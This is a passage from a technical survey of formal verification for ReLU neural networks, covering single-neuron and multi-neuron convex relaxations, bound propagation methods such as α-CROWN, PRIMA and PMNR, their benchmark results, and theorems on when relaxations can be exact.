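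The ceiling does not apply to semidefinite relaxations or to relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. Salman and colleagues exclude both kinds, which can give tighter bounds on some networks.

### When α-CROWN reaches the linear program's value

The dual also explains why optimizing the slopes works. In the linear program's dual, each unstable neuron has a nonnegative weight w₀ for the constraint a ≥ 0 and another, w₁, for a ≥ z. Adding the two weighted constraints gives

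(w₀ + w₁)a ≥ w₁z, or a ≥ αz with α = w₁/(w₀ + w₁).

Choosing a slope is therefore the same as choosing how to divide the weight between the triangle's two lower sides. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that, with the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes can give the same output bounds as the linear program.

The equality requires the intermediate bounds to be no tighter than those the linear program could derive from the earlier layers. Bounds from interval arithmetic or back-substitution meet this condition, but bounds from an exact solver may not.

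For example, suppose the running example has a third neuron, a₃ = max(y − 1, 0), and a MILP has found the exact limits of its input y − 1, which are [−1, 1]. The triangle for this neuron has no points with y − 1 above 1, so the linear program gives the exact bound, a₃ ≤ 1. α-CROWN uses only the chord, a₃ ≤ y/2, and continues back to the input, which allows y to be as large as 3. Its bound on a₃ is therefore 1.5, whatever slopes it uses. Branch and bound also creates limits of this kind when it splits a neuron, which is why β-CROWN includes the split constraints.

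α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed intermediate bounds, because it can optimize those bounds along with the final one. For example, if the third neuron is instead a₃ = max(1 − y, 0), its true maximum is 1. A verifier that uses the lower lines a ≥ z in the first layer to compute this neuron's limits gets −2 ≤ y ≤ 3, so 1 − y lies in [−2, 3]. A linear program that keeps these limits uses the chord a₃ ≤ 0.6(3 − y). Its constraints still imply y ≥ 0, but the chord is already fixed, so its bound is 1.8. α-CROWN can change the first-layer slopes to 0 when it computes the limits. This tightens the limits to [−2, 1] and lowers the chord to (3 − y)/3, which gives the exact bound of 1.

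*Beta-CROWN* notes that many earlier verifiers built their linear programs from intermediate bounds that were far from optimal. In joint optimization, each intermediate bound has its own set of slopes, separate from the output's. A large network would then have too many variables, so β-CROWN shares one set among the neurons of each layer. This leaves on the order of L²d variables for L layers of d neurons.

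Joint optimization does not raise the single-neuron ceiling. A verifier could compute every intermediate bound by solving a triangle linear program, starting from the first layer. Its bounds at each layer would be at least as tight as α-CROWN's, and tightening the bounds can only shrink the triangle. So α-CROWN can be tighter than a linear program with loose fixed bounds, but not tighter than one that optimizes every intermediate bound.

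In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the looseness of bound propagation into geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a layer's pre-activations in a larger, simpler set, and functional loss, which comes from bounding the ReLUs over that set with a linear function. They show that α-CROWN, which encloses the pre-activations in a box and optimizes the slopes of the linear bounds, has no functional loss. For any weights on a layer's activations, some choice of slopes gives a linear lower bound whose minimum over the box equals the true minimum over the box, so only the geometric loss from the box remains.

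In the running example, z₁ and z₂ always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so they lie in a diamond with half the area of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The chords add up to z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2, which equals a₁ + a₂ at the box's corner z₁ = z₂ = 2, where both are 4. No input reaches this corner because it is outside the diamond, but a linear upper bound that holds on the whole box must still be at least 4 there. Back-substitution evaluates the linear bound over the actual inputs and gets 3.

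The loss can be larger when the input set is a Euclidean ball, as in the work of Chiu and colleagues, instead of a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

### How far the ceiling is from the true answer

None of this determines how much the ceiling matters on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this with an experiment that took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared three verifiers:

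- LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's backward pass, used for both the intermediate bounds and the final bound.
- LP-LAST keeps those intermediate bounds and solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL solves a linear program for the lower and upper limit of every hidden neuron, and then for the output. It is the single-neuron ceiling.

One part of the experiment used the MNIST test set of handwritten digits and small fully connected networks. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two of 100. A prefix on each network's name gives the training method: NOR for normal training, ADV for training on adversarial examples found by PGD, and LPD for training that minimizes a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound.

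The table shows bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. PGD bounds this error from below, and LP-ALL and LP-GREEDY bound it from above. The MILP solver ran for up to an hour per problem and gives both a lower and an upper bound, which are equal where it finished every problem.

| Network | ε | PGD | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
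| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
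| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, replacing LP-GREEDY with LP-ALL lowers the upper bound on the true error by almost 10 percentage points. The true error is at most 34.37%, so LP-ALL still fails to certify at least 27% of the test images even though the network is robust on them. LP-ALL closes at most about a quarter of the gap between LP-GREEDY's bound and the true error. This is strong evidence that a better single-neuron method would not have been enough to close the gap on this network.

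The second row is much weaker evidence because the MILP solver left so many problems unsolved that LP-ALL's 97.95% could be anywhere from 4 to 45 points too high.

The LPD networks have smaller gaps because their training favours networks that this kind of relaxation can verify. At ε = 0.1, LP-ALL overestimates the exact error by 2.8 points and LP-GREEDY by 3.9. At ε = 0.3, solving the linear programs cuts the overestimate from 7 points with LP-GREEDY to only 0.3 with LP-ALL. Salman and colleagues play this down because the network at that setting misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed images. Still, the ceiling is almost exact there, so its gap from the exact error depends heavily on the network.

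The other part of the experiment measured radii and included convolutional networks. For each image, a binary search with each verifier finds the largest ε it can certify, and a PGD search finds an upper bound on the true radius. The table gives mean radii on MNIST in thousandths of the pixel range.

| Network | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional, normal training | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
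| Deeper convolutional, normal training | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 43.3 |
| Nine hidden layers of 500, ADV training | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |
| Small convolutional, LPD training | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |

Salman and colleagues report that PGD's radii are 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii on MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times on those with LPD training. For CIFAR-10 they report 1.5 to 2 times, although LP-ALL's median gaps in their results correspond to factors of about 1.3 to 2.1. Untrained networks with random weights also have gaps, with median factors of about 1.7 to 4.1, so training alone does not explain them.

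In the first three rows, LP-ALL certifies radii 26 to 43 percent larger than LP-GREEDY's. Most of this gain comes from the intermediate bounds, since LP-LAST, which optimizes only the last step, achieves little of it. This is consistent with why α-CROWN gains from joint optimization. But even LP-ALL's radii are far below PGD's.

The radius results are less reliable than the error results. Solving a linear program for every neuron took so much computation that Salman and colleagues used only ten images per dataset. Their searches with LP-LAST and LP-ALL also had a tolerance of 5 percent of LP-GREEDY's radius. In the last row of the table, both programs have a mean radius exactly 5 percent above LP-GREEDY's, so the search may have been too coarse to separate them. On one untrained CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST's mean radius was even below LP-GREEDY's, although LP-LAST certifies everything that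 LP-GREEDY certifies. Small differences in radius between the three verifiers are therefore unreliable.

PGD gives only an upper bound on the true radius, so part of each gap may come from a weak attack rather than a loose relaxation. The MILP results distinguish these two causes, but only for fully connected networks with 200 or 500 hidden neurons. The experiment shows that the ceiling can be far below the true radius on small networks and suggests the same for larger ones. It cannot establish the typical gap for modern architectures.

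### Functions that no single-neuron relaxation can analyse exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation can be loose on one and exact on another. Choosing a network that is easy to analyse might therefore be a way around the ceiling. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies when such a network exists. The paper calls a network's analysis precise if, on every input box, the relaxation's bounds on the output equal the function's exact minimum and maximum.

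The requirement to be exact on every box matters because a network can be built so that interval arithmetic is exact on one box but not on others. On the box [−1, 1]², the running example's y never exceeds 2, so adding one neuron to get the output 2 − max(2 − y, 0) does not change the function there. Interval arithmetic bounds y by [0, 4] and 2 − y by [−2, 2], so it bounds both the new neuron's output and the network's output by [0, 2], which is exact. But the network's designer has to know the maximum of y in advance to choose the constant 2. If both inputs range only over [−0.5, 0.5], the true maximum of y is 1, but interval arithmetic on the same network gives 2.

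Baader and colleagues found that tighter relaxations can precisely analyse more functions of one variable. They considered continuous, piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The table shows for which classes of these functions there is always a finite network that a given relaxation can analyse precisely.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
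| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with the same lower line for every neuron | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron, over a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

Interval arithmetic can bound monotone functions exactly because a network can build them from steps. Each step uses two nested ReLUs, one to cut off values below the step and one to cut off values above it. But interval arithmetic fails even on |x|. The obvious network is max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic adds the maxima of the two terms, which occur at opposite ends, and gets an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that no ReLU network for |x| gives exact bounds on every interval.

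The triangle is exact on that network. The two chords are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. Every neuron in this construction reaches the ends of its range at the ends of the input interval, so all the chords are exact at those two points, and a convex function has its maximum at one of them. The running example lacks this property because z₁ reaches 2 where z₂ is in the middle of its range.

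The triangle also allows a wider choice of networks. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and each kink needs a ReLU that can be active on either the left or the right of the kink. The triangle's analysis is precise for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. Baader and colleagues prove that, with DeepPoly's lower line fixed at a ≥ 0, exactly one network made of a constant plus positively weighted ReLUs of this kind is precise. Fixing the line at a ≥ z instead allows precise analysis of the same functions, since replacing max(x, 0) with x + max(−x, 0) switches between the two lower lines.

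These positive results do not extend to functions of two variables. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) can be analyzed precisely with the triangle relaxation. The maximum is convex and increases in both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range. The simplest network for it is x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). On [0, 1]², the chord for its one neuron is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound is 3/2, whereas the true maximum is 1.

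The proof reduces every other network to this one:

1. A finite network has only finitely many linear regions. Some point on the line x₁ = x₂ therefore has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either stays in one phase or switches exactly on that line.
2. In this neighbourhood, sums and compositions of such ReLUs simplify to a linear function plus a multiple of max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Each simplification gives a triangle analysis at least as tight as before.
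3. Since the result must equal the maximum, it has to be x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), up to shifting and scaling. The triangle is loose on that network, so it is also loose on the original one.

The same argument applies to the running example. Near a point (t, t) with t > 0, its function is x₁ + max(x₁, x₂), and the reduction leads to x₁ + x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). On a small box extending r in each direction from (t, t), the true maximum is 2t + 2r, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2t + 3r. So redesigning the network cannot make single-neuron bounds exact on every box.

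The impossibility theorem concerns exactness and does not set a minimum error on a fixed box. Baader and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some finite ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box. Even the loosest relaxation can therefore be nearly exact on a network built for it. The large gaps that Salman and colleagues measured are properties of the networks they trained, and the impossibility theorem does not predict the size of those gaps.

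Multi-neuron relaxations avoid some of these limits because they can precisely analyse every piecewise linear function of one variable with a single hidden layer. However, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the barrier extends to these relaxations too.

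## Linear relaxations that treat several neurons or inputs together

A verifier can give tighter bounds than single-neuron methods can and still use only linear constraints. It can relax each neuron as a function of all its inputs, not just of their weighted sum, or it can constrain the activations of several neurons jointly. In the running example, the best bound from any single-neuron method is y ≤ 3, while both of these approaches give the exact bound, y ≤ 2, and prove the property.

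### Relaxing a neuron over its whole input vector

The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's activation a only to its pre-activation z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) leave out z and relate a directly to the neuron's inputs. They still treat each neuron separately.

In the running example, a₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0). Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₁, which is never negative, so a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁. Exchanging the inputs gives a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The same argument for the second neuron gives a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Therefore

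y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

The first neuron's chord is 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. The new constraints replace this average with the smaller of the two. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the triangle allows both activations to be 1.5, but the new constraints allow only the true value, 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues take the convex hull of all pairs (x, a) for inputs x in a box. At a corner of the box, this hull contains only the true activation, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. The triangle relaxation can be very loose there. For example, if a neuron adds n inputs between −1 and 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1, then z = 0 and the activation is 0. But z ranges over [−n, n], so the triangle's upper edge allows an activation of n/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

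They also give a formula for the hull's upper constraints. For a neuron with weights wᵢ, let lowᵢ be the end of input i's range where wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and highᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. Each set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0, paired with an input h that would make ℓ negative if added to I, gives one constraint:

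a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h), summing over i in I.

For the first neuron of the running example, I = {1} and h = 2 give ℓ(I) = 0, so the last term vanishes and the constraint is a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁.

A neuron with ten inputs can need 1,260 of these constraints, and the maximum grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But a verifier only needs the ones its current solution violates. To find the most violated constraint at a point x, it sorts the inputs by how far each is from its low end, as a fraction of its range, and adds them to I in that order. It stops before the first input that would make ℓ negative, and that input is h. A refined version of this search takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so a linear program with the full hull of every neuron can be solved in polynomial time.

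Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle's linear program, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated constraint for each neuron and solving again. If the solver returns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the running example, the first round adds a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which are enough to give the exact bound. FastC2V works without a linear programming solver. It runs back-substitution with CROWN's lines, then makes a forward pass to recover the activations that produced the bound. Wherever an activation violates one of the new constraints, FastC2V replaces the neuron's chord with that constraint, then repeats back-substitution.

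The hull over the input box lies inside the triangle if the triangle's limits l and u come from interval arithmetic on the same box. With tighter limits, the triangle can exclude points that the hull allows. Take the third neuron added to the running example earlier, a₃ = max(y − 1, 0), with the exact limits [−1, 1] on its input. At a₁ = a₂ = 1, the chord limits a₃ to at most 1. The hull over the box 0 ≤ a₁, a₂ ≤ 2 allows 1.5, halfway between the values at (0, 0) and (2, 2). OptC2V avoids this problem by keeping the triangle's constraints and adding to them, so by the inclusion rule it certifies everything that the triangle program certifies. FastC2V has no such guarantee. It also isn't always at least as tight as CROWN over a whole run, because tighter intermediate bounds can switch CROWN's lower lines.

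The experiments used the first 1,000 test images for each network, skipping those the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method certified and its average time per image on a 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon E5-2699 processor with 128 GB of memory. A name such as 5×100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed.

| Network and ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | Limit from attack |
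| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 8×100, 0.026 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19.3 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 5×200, 0.015 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25.2 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 8×200, 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.12 | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 746 |
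| MNIST ConvBig, 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15.3 s) | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

On every network except ConvBig, FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program in less time, even though it uses only one upper and one lower bound per neuron. A well-chosen constraint on the inputs helped more than using both of the triangle's lower lines. OptC2V certified more than twice as many images as the triangle program on the 5×100 network. Across the networks, it took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long. ConvBig and the CIFAR-10 network, which were trained for robustness, left less room for improvement.

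### Constraining several neurons jointly

A joint relaxation computes the convex hull of a group of neurons' pre-activations and activations together. How much tighter it is than relaxing each neuron separately depends on the set of pre-activations it starts from.

If the verifier in the running example uses only the limits −2 ≤ z₁, z₂ ≤ 2, the joint hull over this box is just the two triangles combined, and the bound remains 3. For example, the hull contains the point with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, which is three quarters of the way from the corner (−2, −2), where both activations are 0, to the corner (2, 2), where both are 2.

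The true diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, excludes both corners. Over the diamond, the joint hull satisfies

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The two sides are equal at all four corners of the diamond. Since the left side is convex in z₁ and z₂, the constraint holds throughout the diamond. Substituting z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. The two chords sum to (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, so the joint bound is lower by exactly 1, entirely because it keeps the correlation between z₁ and z₂.

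Singh and colleagues introduced joint relaxations of this kind in 2019 with kPoly, which computes exact convex hulls for small groups of ReLUs. Exact hulls take a long time to compute, which restricts the number and size of the groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, compute approximate hulls instead, so that their verifier can process up to a hundred times as many groups. PRIMA treats each layer in four steps:

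1. It divides the unstable neurons into sets, of 50 or 100 in most of the ReLU experiments, and forms overlapping groups of k neurons within each set. A limit on how many neurons two groups may share controls the number of groups.
2. For each group, it bounds every sum of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. A fast verifier such as DeepPoly supplies these bounds.
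3. It splits the resulting region by the sign of each pre-activation, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece. It then adds the activations one at a time and takes the hull of neighbouring pieces.
4. It adds the constraints from all groups to a linear program for the whole network.

For k = 2, the second step bounds z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which describes the diamond exactly. The third step starts with a₂. On the half of the diamond where z₁ ≤ 0, the hull gives 2a₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2, and on the other half it gives 2a₂ ≤ −z₁ + z₂ + 2. The step then adds a₁, which is 0 on the first half and z₁ on the second. This gives 2a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2 on both halves, so the constraint also holds for their joint hull. Müller and colleagues derive the same constraint in an example that uses this diamond with one corner cut off.

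PRIMA is faster because it approximates the hulls in the third step. It converts each hull problem into an equivalent problem of intersecting two polytopes. The standard method adds one constraint at a time, and each addition can increase the number of vertices quadratically. PRIMA adds them all at once and may miss some vertices of the intersection, which makes the hull larger and the result looser but still sound. The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions. For a group of four ReLUs, it takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with several minutes for an exact hull. Müller and colleagues still used k = 3 in all their experiments, because many small groups worked better than a few large ones.

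If the linear program also keeps the triangle constraints, adding constraints from groups can never loosen its bound. PRIMA is not similarly guaranteed to be at least as tight as kPoly, because PRIMA uses more groups but kPoly computes each hull exactly.

Joint relaxations of unstable neurons and relaxations over the input vector don't dominate each other either. For the output y − x₁ in the running example, the joint constraint gives the exact upper bound, 1. The input-vector constraints give 2, because at x₁ = x₂ = 0 they allow both activations to be 1. The ranking is reversed for the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues point out that this network has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of 1.5. The input-vector constraints give the exact bound, 1.

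Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with both earlier methods on many of the same networks. They used ε = 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network and ε = 8/255 for the residual network. The table again shows how many of the first 1,000 images were certified and the average time per image.

| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Limit from attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 5×100 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
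| MNIST 8×100 | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 459 (346 s) | not reported | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 residual | 245 (91 s) | not reported | 249 (64 s) | 290 |

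PRIMA certified the most images on all eight networks, but its joint constraints may not be responsible for the whole gain, because it also used techniques that OptC2V did not. On the fully connected networks, it tightened the intermediate bounds with linear programs, and with a MILP for the second ReLU layer. On the convolutional networks, it described some neurons in the last layers exactly.

The times are only a rough guide because the verifiers ran on different hardware. PRIMA ran on a 20-core Intel Xeon Silver 4114 for the fully connected networks, and on an Intel i9-9900K with an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card for the convolutional ones. OptC2V ran on the Xeon E5-2699. β-CROWN, running on a graphics card, certified 462 images on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network and 493 on ConvBig, more than PRIMA on both.

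PRIMA can also handle other activation functions. On eight tanh and sigmoid networks, it certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly, but it took 28 to 336 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took at most one second. Müller and colleagues also used PRIMA to bound the steering angle predicted by a self-driving network with over 100,000 neurons. At ε = 2/255, the certified range was 16.54° wide on average with PRIMA, compared with 19.63° with a GPU version of DeepPoly.

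### Cutting planes in bound propagation

A verifier can also get joint constraints from a MILP solver instead of computing hulls for chosen groups. These solvers generate cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every exact solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, the first bound-propagation method that could use arbitrary cutting planes. Its cuts can connect neurons in different layers.

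The running example shows how a cut can enter back-substitution. The joint constraint means that z₁ + z₂ + 2 − 2a₁ − 2a₂ is never negative, so adding γ times this expression to y gives a valid upper bound for any γ ≥ 0:

y ≤ (1 − 2γ)(a₁ + a₂) + γ(z₁ + z₂ + 2).

If γ is between 0 and 1/2, replacing the activations with their chords gives y ≤ 3 − 2γ. This bound equals the old one, 3, at γ = 0 and the exact value, 2, at γ = 1/2. A verifier can search for γ by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes. Since γ = 0 is always available, the best bound with the cut is at least as tight as the best bound without it, provided the intermediate bounds are the same. If the cut is valid, the bound is sound for any choice of γ.

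BICCOS (Zhou et al., 2024) gets its cuts from branch and bound. Suppose the verifier has already proven the case z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 of the running example, where y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. It can then exclude this case from the rest of the search with the cut δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the neurons' phase variables in the MILP. The MILP also contains a₁ ≤ 2δ₁ and a₂ ≤ 2δ₂, so the remaining cases satisfy y ≤ 2 without further splitting. Such a cut removes some values that the network can produce, but the verifier has already proven the property for them.

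Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, point out limitations of both sources. Solving MILPs may not scale to larger networks, and cuts derived from branching are not available for the bounds a verifier computes before branching.

### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

Shmuel and Katz reduce computation by generating joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They call this method partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR) and have built it into Marabou, a complete verifier.

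PMNR first runs DeepPoly. It then scores each unstable neuron by estimating how widely the output could still range once the neuron's phase is fixed. The score adapts a rule for choosing which neuron to split. PMNR picks the layer with the highest total score and the highest-scoring neurons in it. It forms sums and differences of these neurons' activations, each minus a multiple of its pre-activation. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

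PMNR bounds one of these sums by solving a dual problem with the neurons relaxed, then solving it again for every combination of their phases. The loosest bound over all combinations is valid for the whole input set. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network. The procedure repeats up to ten times. Shmuel and Katz prove that PMNR's final bounds are at least as tight as those of the single-neuron method it starts from, provided the last step never returns a looser bound than it received.

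In the worked example, DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], which does not prove that the output is positive. Adding 12 constraints that cover all four unstable neurons tightens the range to [0.1, 26.1]. PMNR gets the same range with eight constraints for two neurons. It reduces the number of constraints by more on larger networks, because the number it generates per round does not depend on network size.

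The experiments compared three versions of Marabou that differ only in whether they compute the initial bounds with DeepPoly, PMNR, or PMNR-ALL, a variant that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. All three then use DeepPoly while branching. The networks are fully connected MNIST classifiers, and each run had two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a time limit of 14,100 seconds. The table shows the number of queries solved and the average time over solved queries.

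| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
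| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

PMNR solved 301 of the 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly and 94 for PMNR-ALL. PMNR was a good compromise on these networks, but 65 of its 99 additional solutions over DeepPoly came from a single network. The last four networks in the table were also tested on only one image, with ε between 0.02 and 0.08. On the bilinear network, PMNR-ALL solved all 36 queries and PMNR only 29, so relaxing fewer neurons can mean solving fewer queries when there is enough time for the full method.

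Shmuel and Katz report that PMNR reduced the average time per solved query by 17 percent compared with DeepPoly. This figure is hard to interpret because the two averages cover different queries. DeepPoly was faster on dozens of easy queries, where the tighter initial bounds were unnecessary. The experiments show that PMNR saves computation compared with its own all-neuron variant, but they didn't include established methods such as PRIMA and kPoly.

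### Whether joint relaxations can be exact

Mao and colleagues ask whether a multi-neuron relaxation with unlimited resources would always be exact. They first consider the strongest layer-wise relaxation, which computes the full convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs over everything the previous layer's relaxation allows, and find that its error can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof uses a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons in its first hidden layer, a₁ = max(x + 1, 0) and a₂ = max(x, 0). The later layers compute

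2|a₁ − 1| + 2|a₂ − 1/2|.

As x increases from −1 to 1, the point (a₁, a₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The output is never below 1 on this path. But the convex hull of the path contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between its two ends, where the output is 0. The constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they must be valid for every point the first layer's relaxation allows. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, and multiplying the output weights by T makes the error at least T.

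Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. A joint hull of all L layers is exact, but if the hull covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however close to one, Mao and colleagues can construct a network with an arbitrarily large error. They take a network like the one above and insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between its two parts, until no joint hull is deep enough to connect them. The result, which they call the universal convex barrier, also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, and they have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Like the single-neuron theorems, the result doesn't predict the error on trained networks.

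Changing the network can restore exactness. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any network and any input polytope, there is another network that computes the same function on that polytope and for which the layer-wise relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction is impractical because it clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which are the values the verifier is meant to compute.

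Their claim that no single-neuron relaxation can do this relies on an uneven comparison. Clipping also makes interval arithmetic exact if the new network may depend on the input set, as the earlier example with 2 − max(2 − y, 0) showed. The impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues concerns the harder task of finding one network that works for every box.

The triangle relaxation fails at this harder task for the maximum of two inputs, but a relaxation that uses the whole input vector succeeds. It gives exact bounds on every box for the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), because the output is linear in x₂ and the activation, so taking the convex hull does not change the output's maximum. Mao and colleagues extend the construction to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by comparing the inputs one after another.

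The bounds also become exact if the verifier splits the input set into polytopes whose images remain convex through every layer. The running example meets this condition without splitting, even though both of its neurons are unstable. A single-neuron method can generally guarantee an exact bound only when every neuron is stable, which requires splitting the example into four cases. Mao and colleagues prove that if each method stops splitting once its condition is met, branch and bound with the strongest layer-wise relaxation never needs more cases than with a single-neuron relaxation under the worst splitting order. They also report an example where the stronger relaxation needs exponentially fewer cases than DeepPoly.

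A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop as soon as its bound is good enough. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the triangle relaxation needs three cases instead of four: z₁ ≤ 0, and the two phases of the second neuron when z₁ ≥ 0. The theorem also concerns only the number of cases, and a full convex hull of every layer takes far too much computation for large networks. Mao and colleagues leave designing a practical algorithm to future work.

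## Where semidefinite relaxations rank

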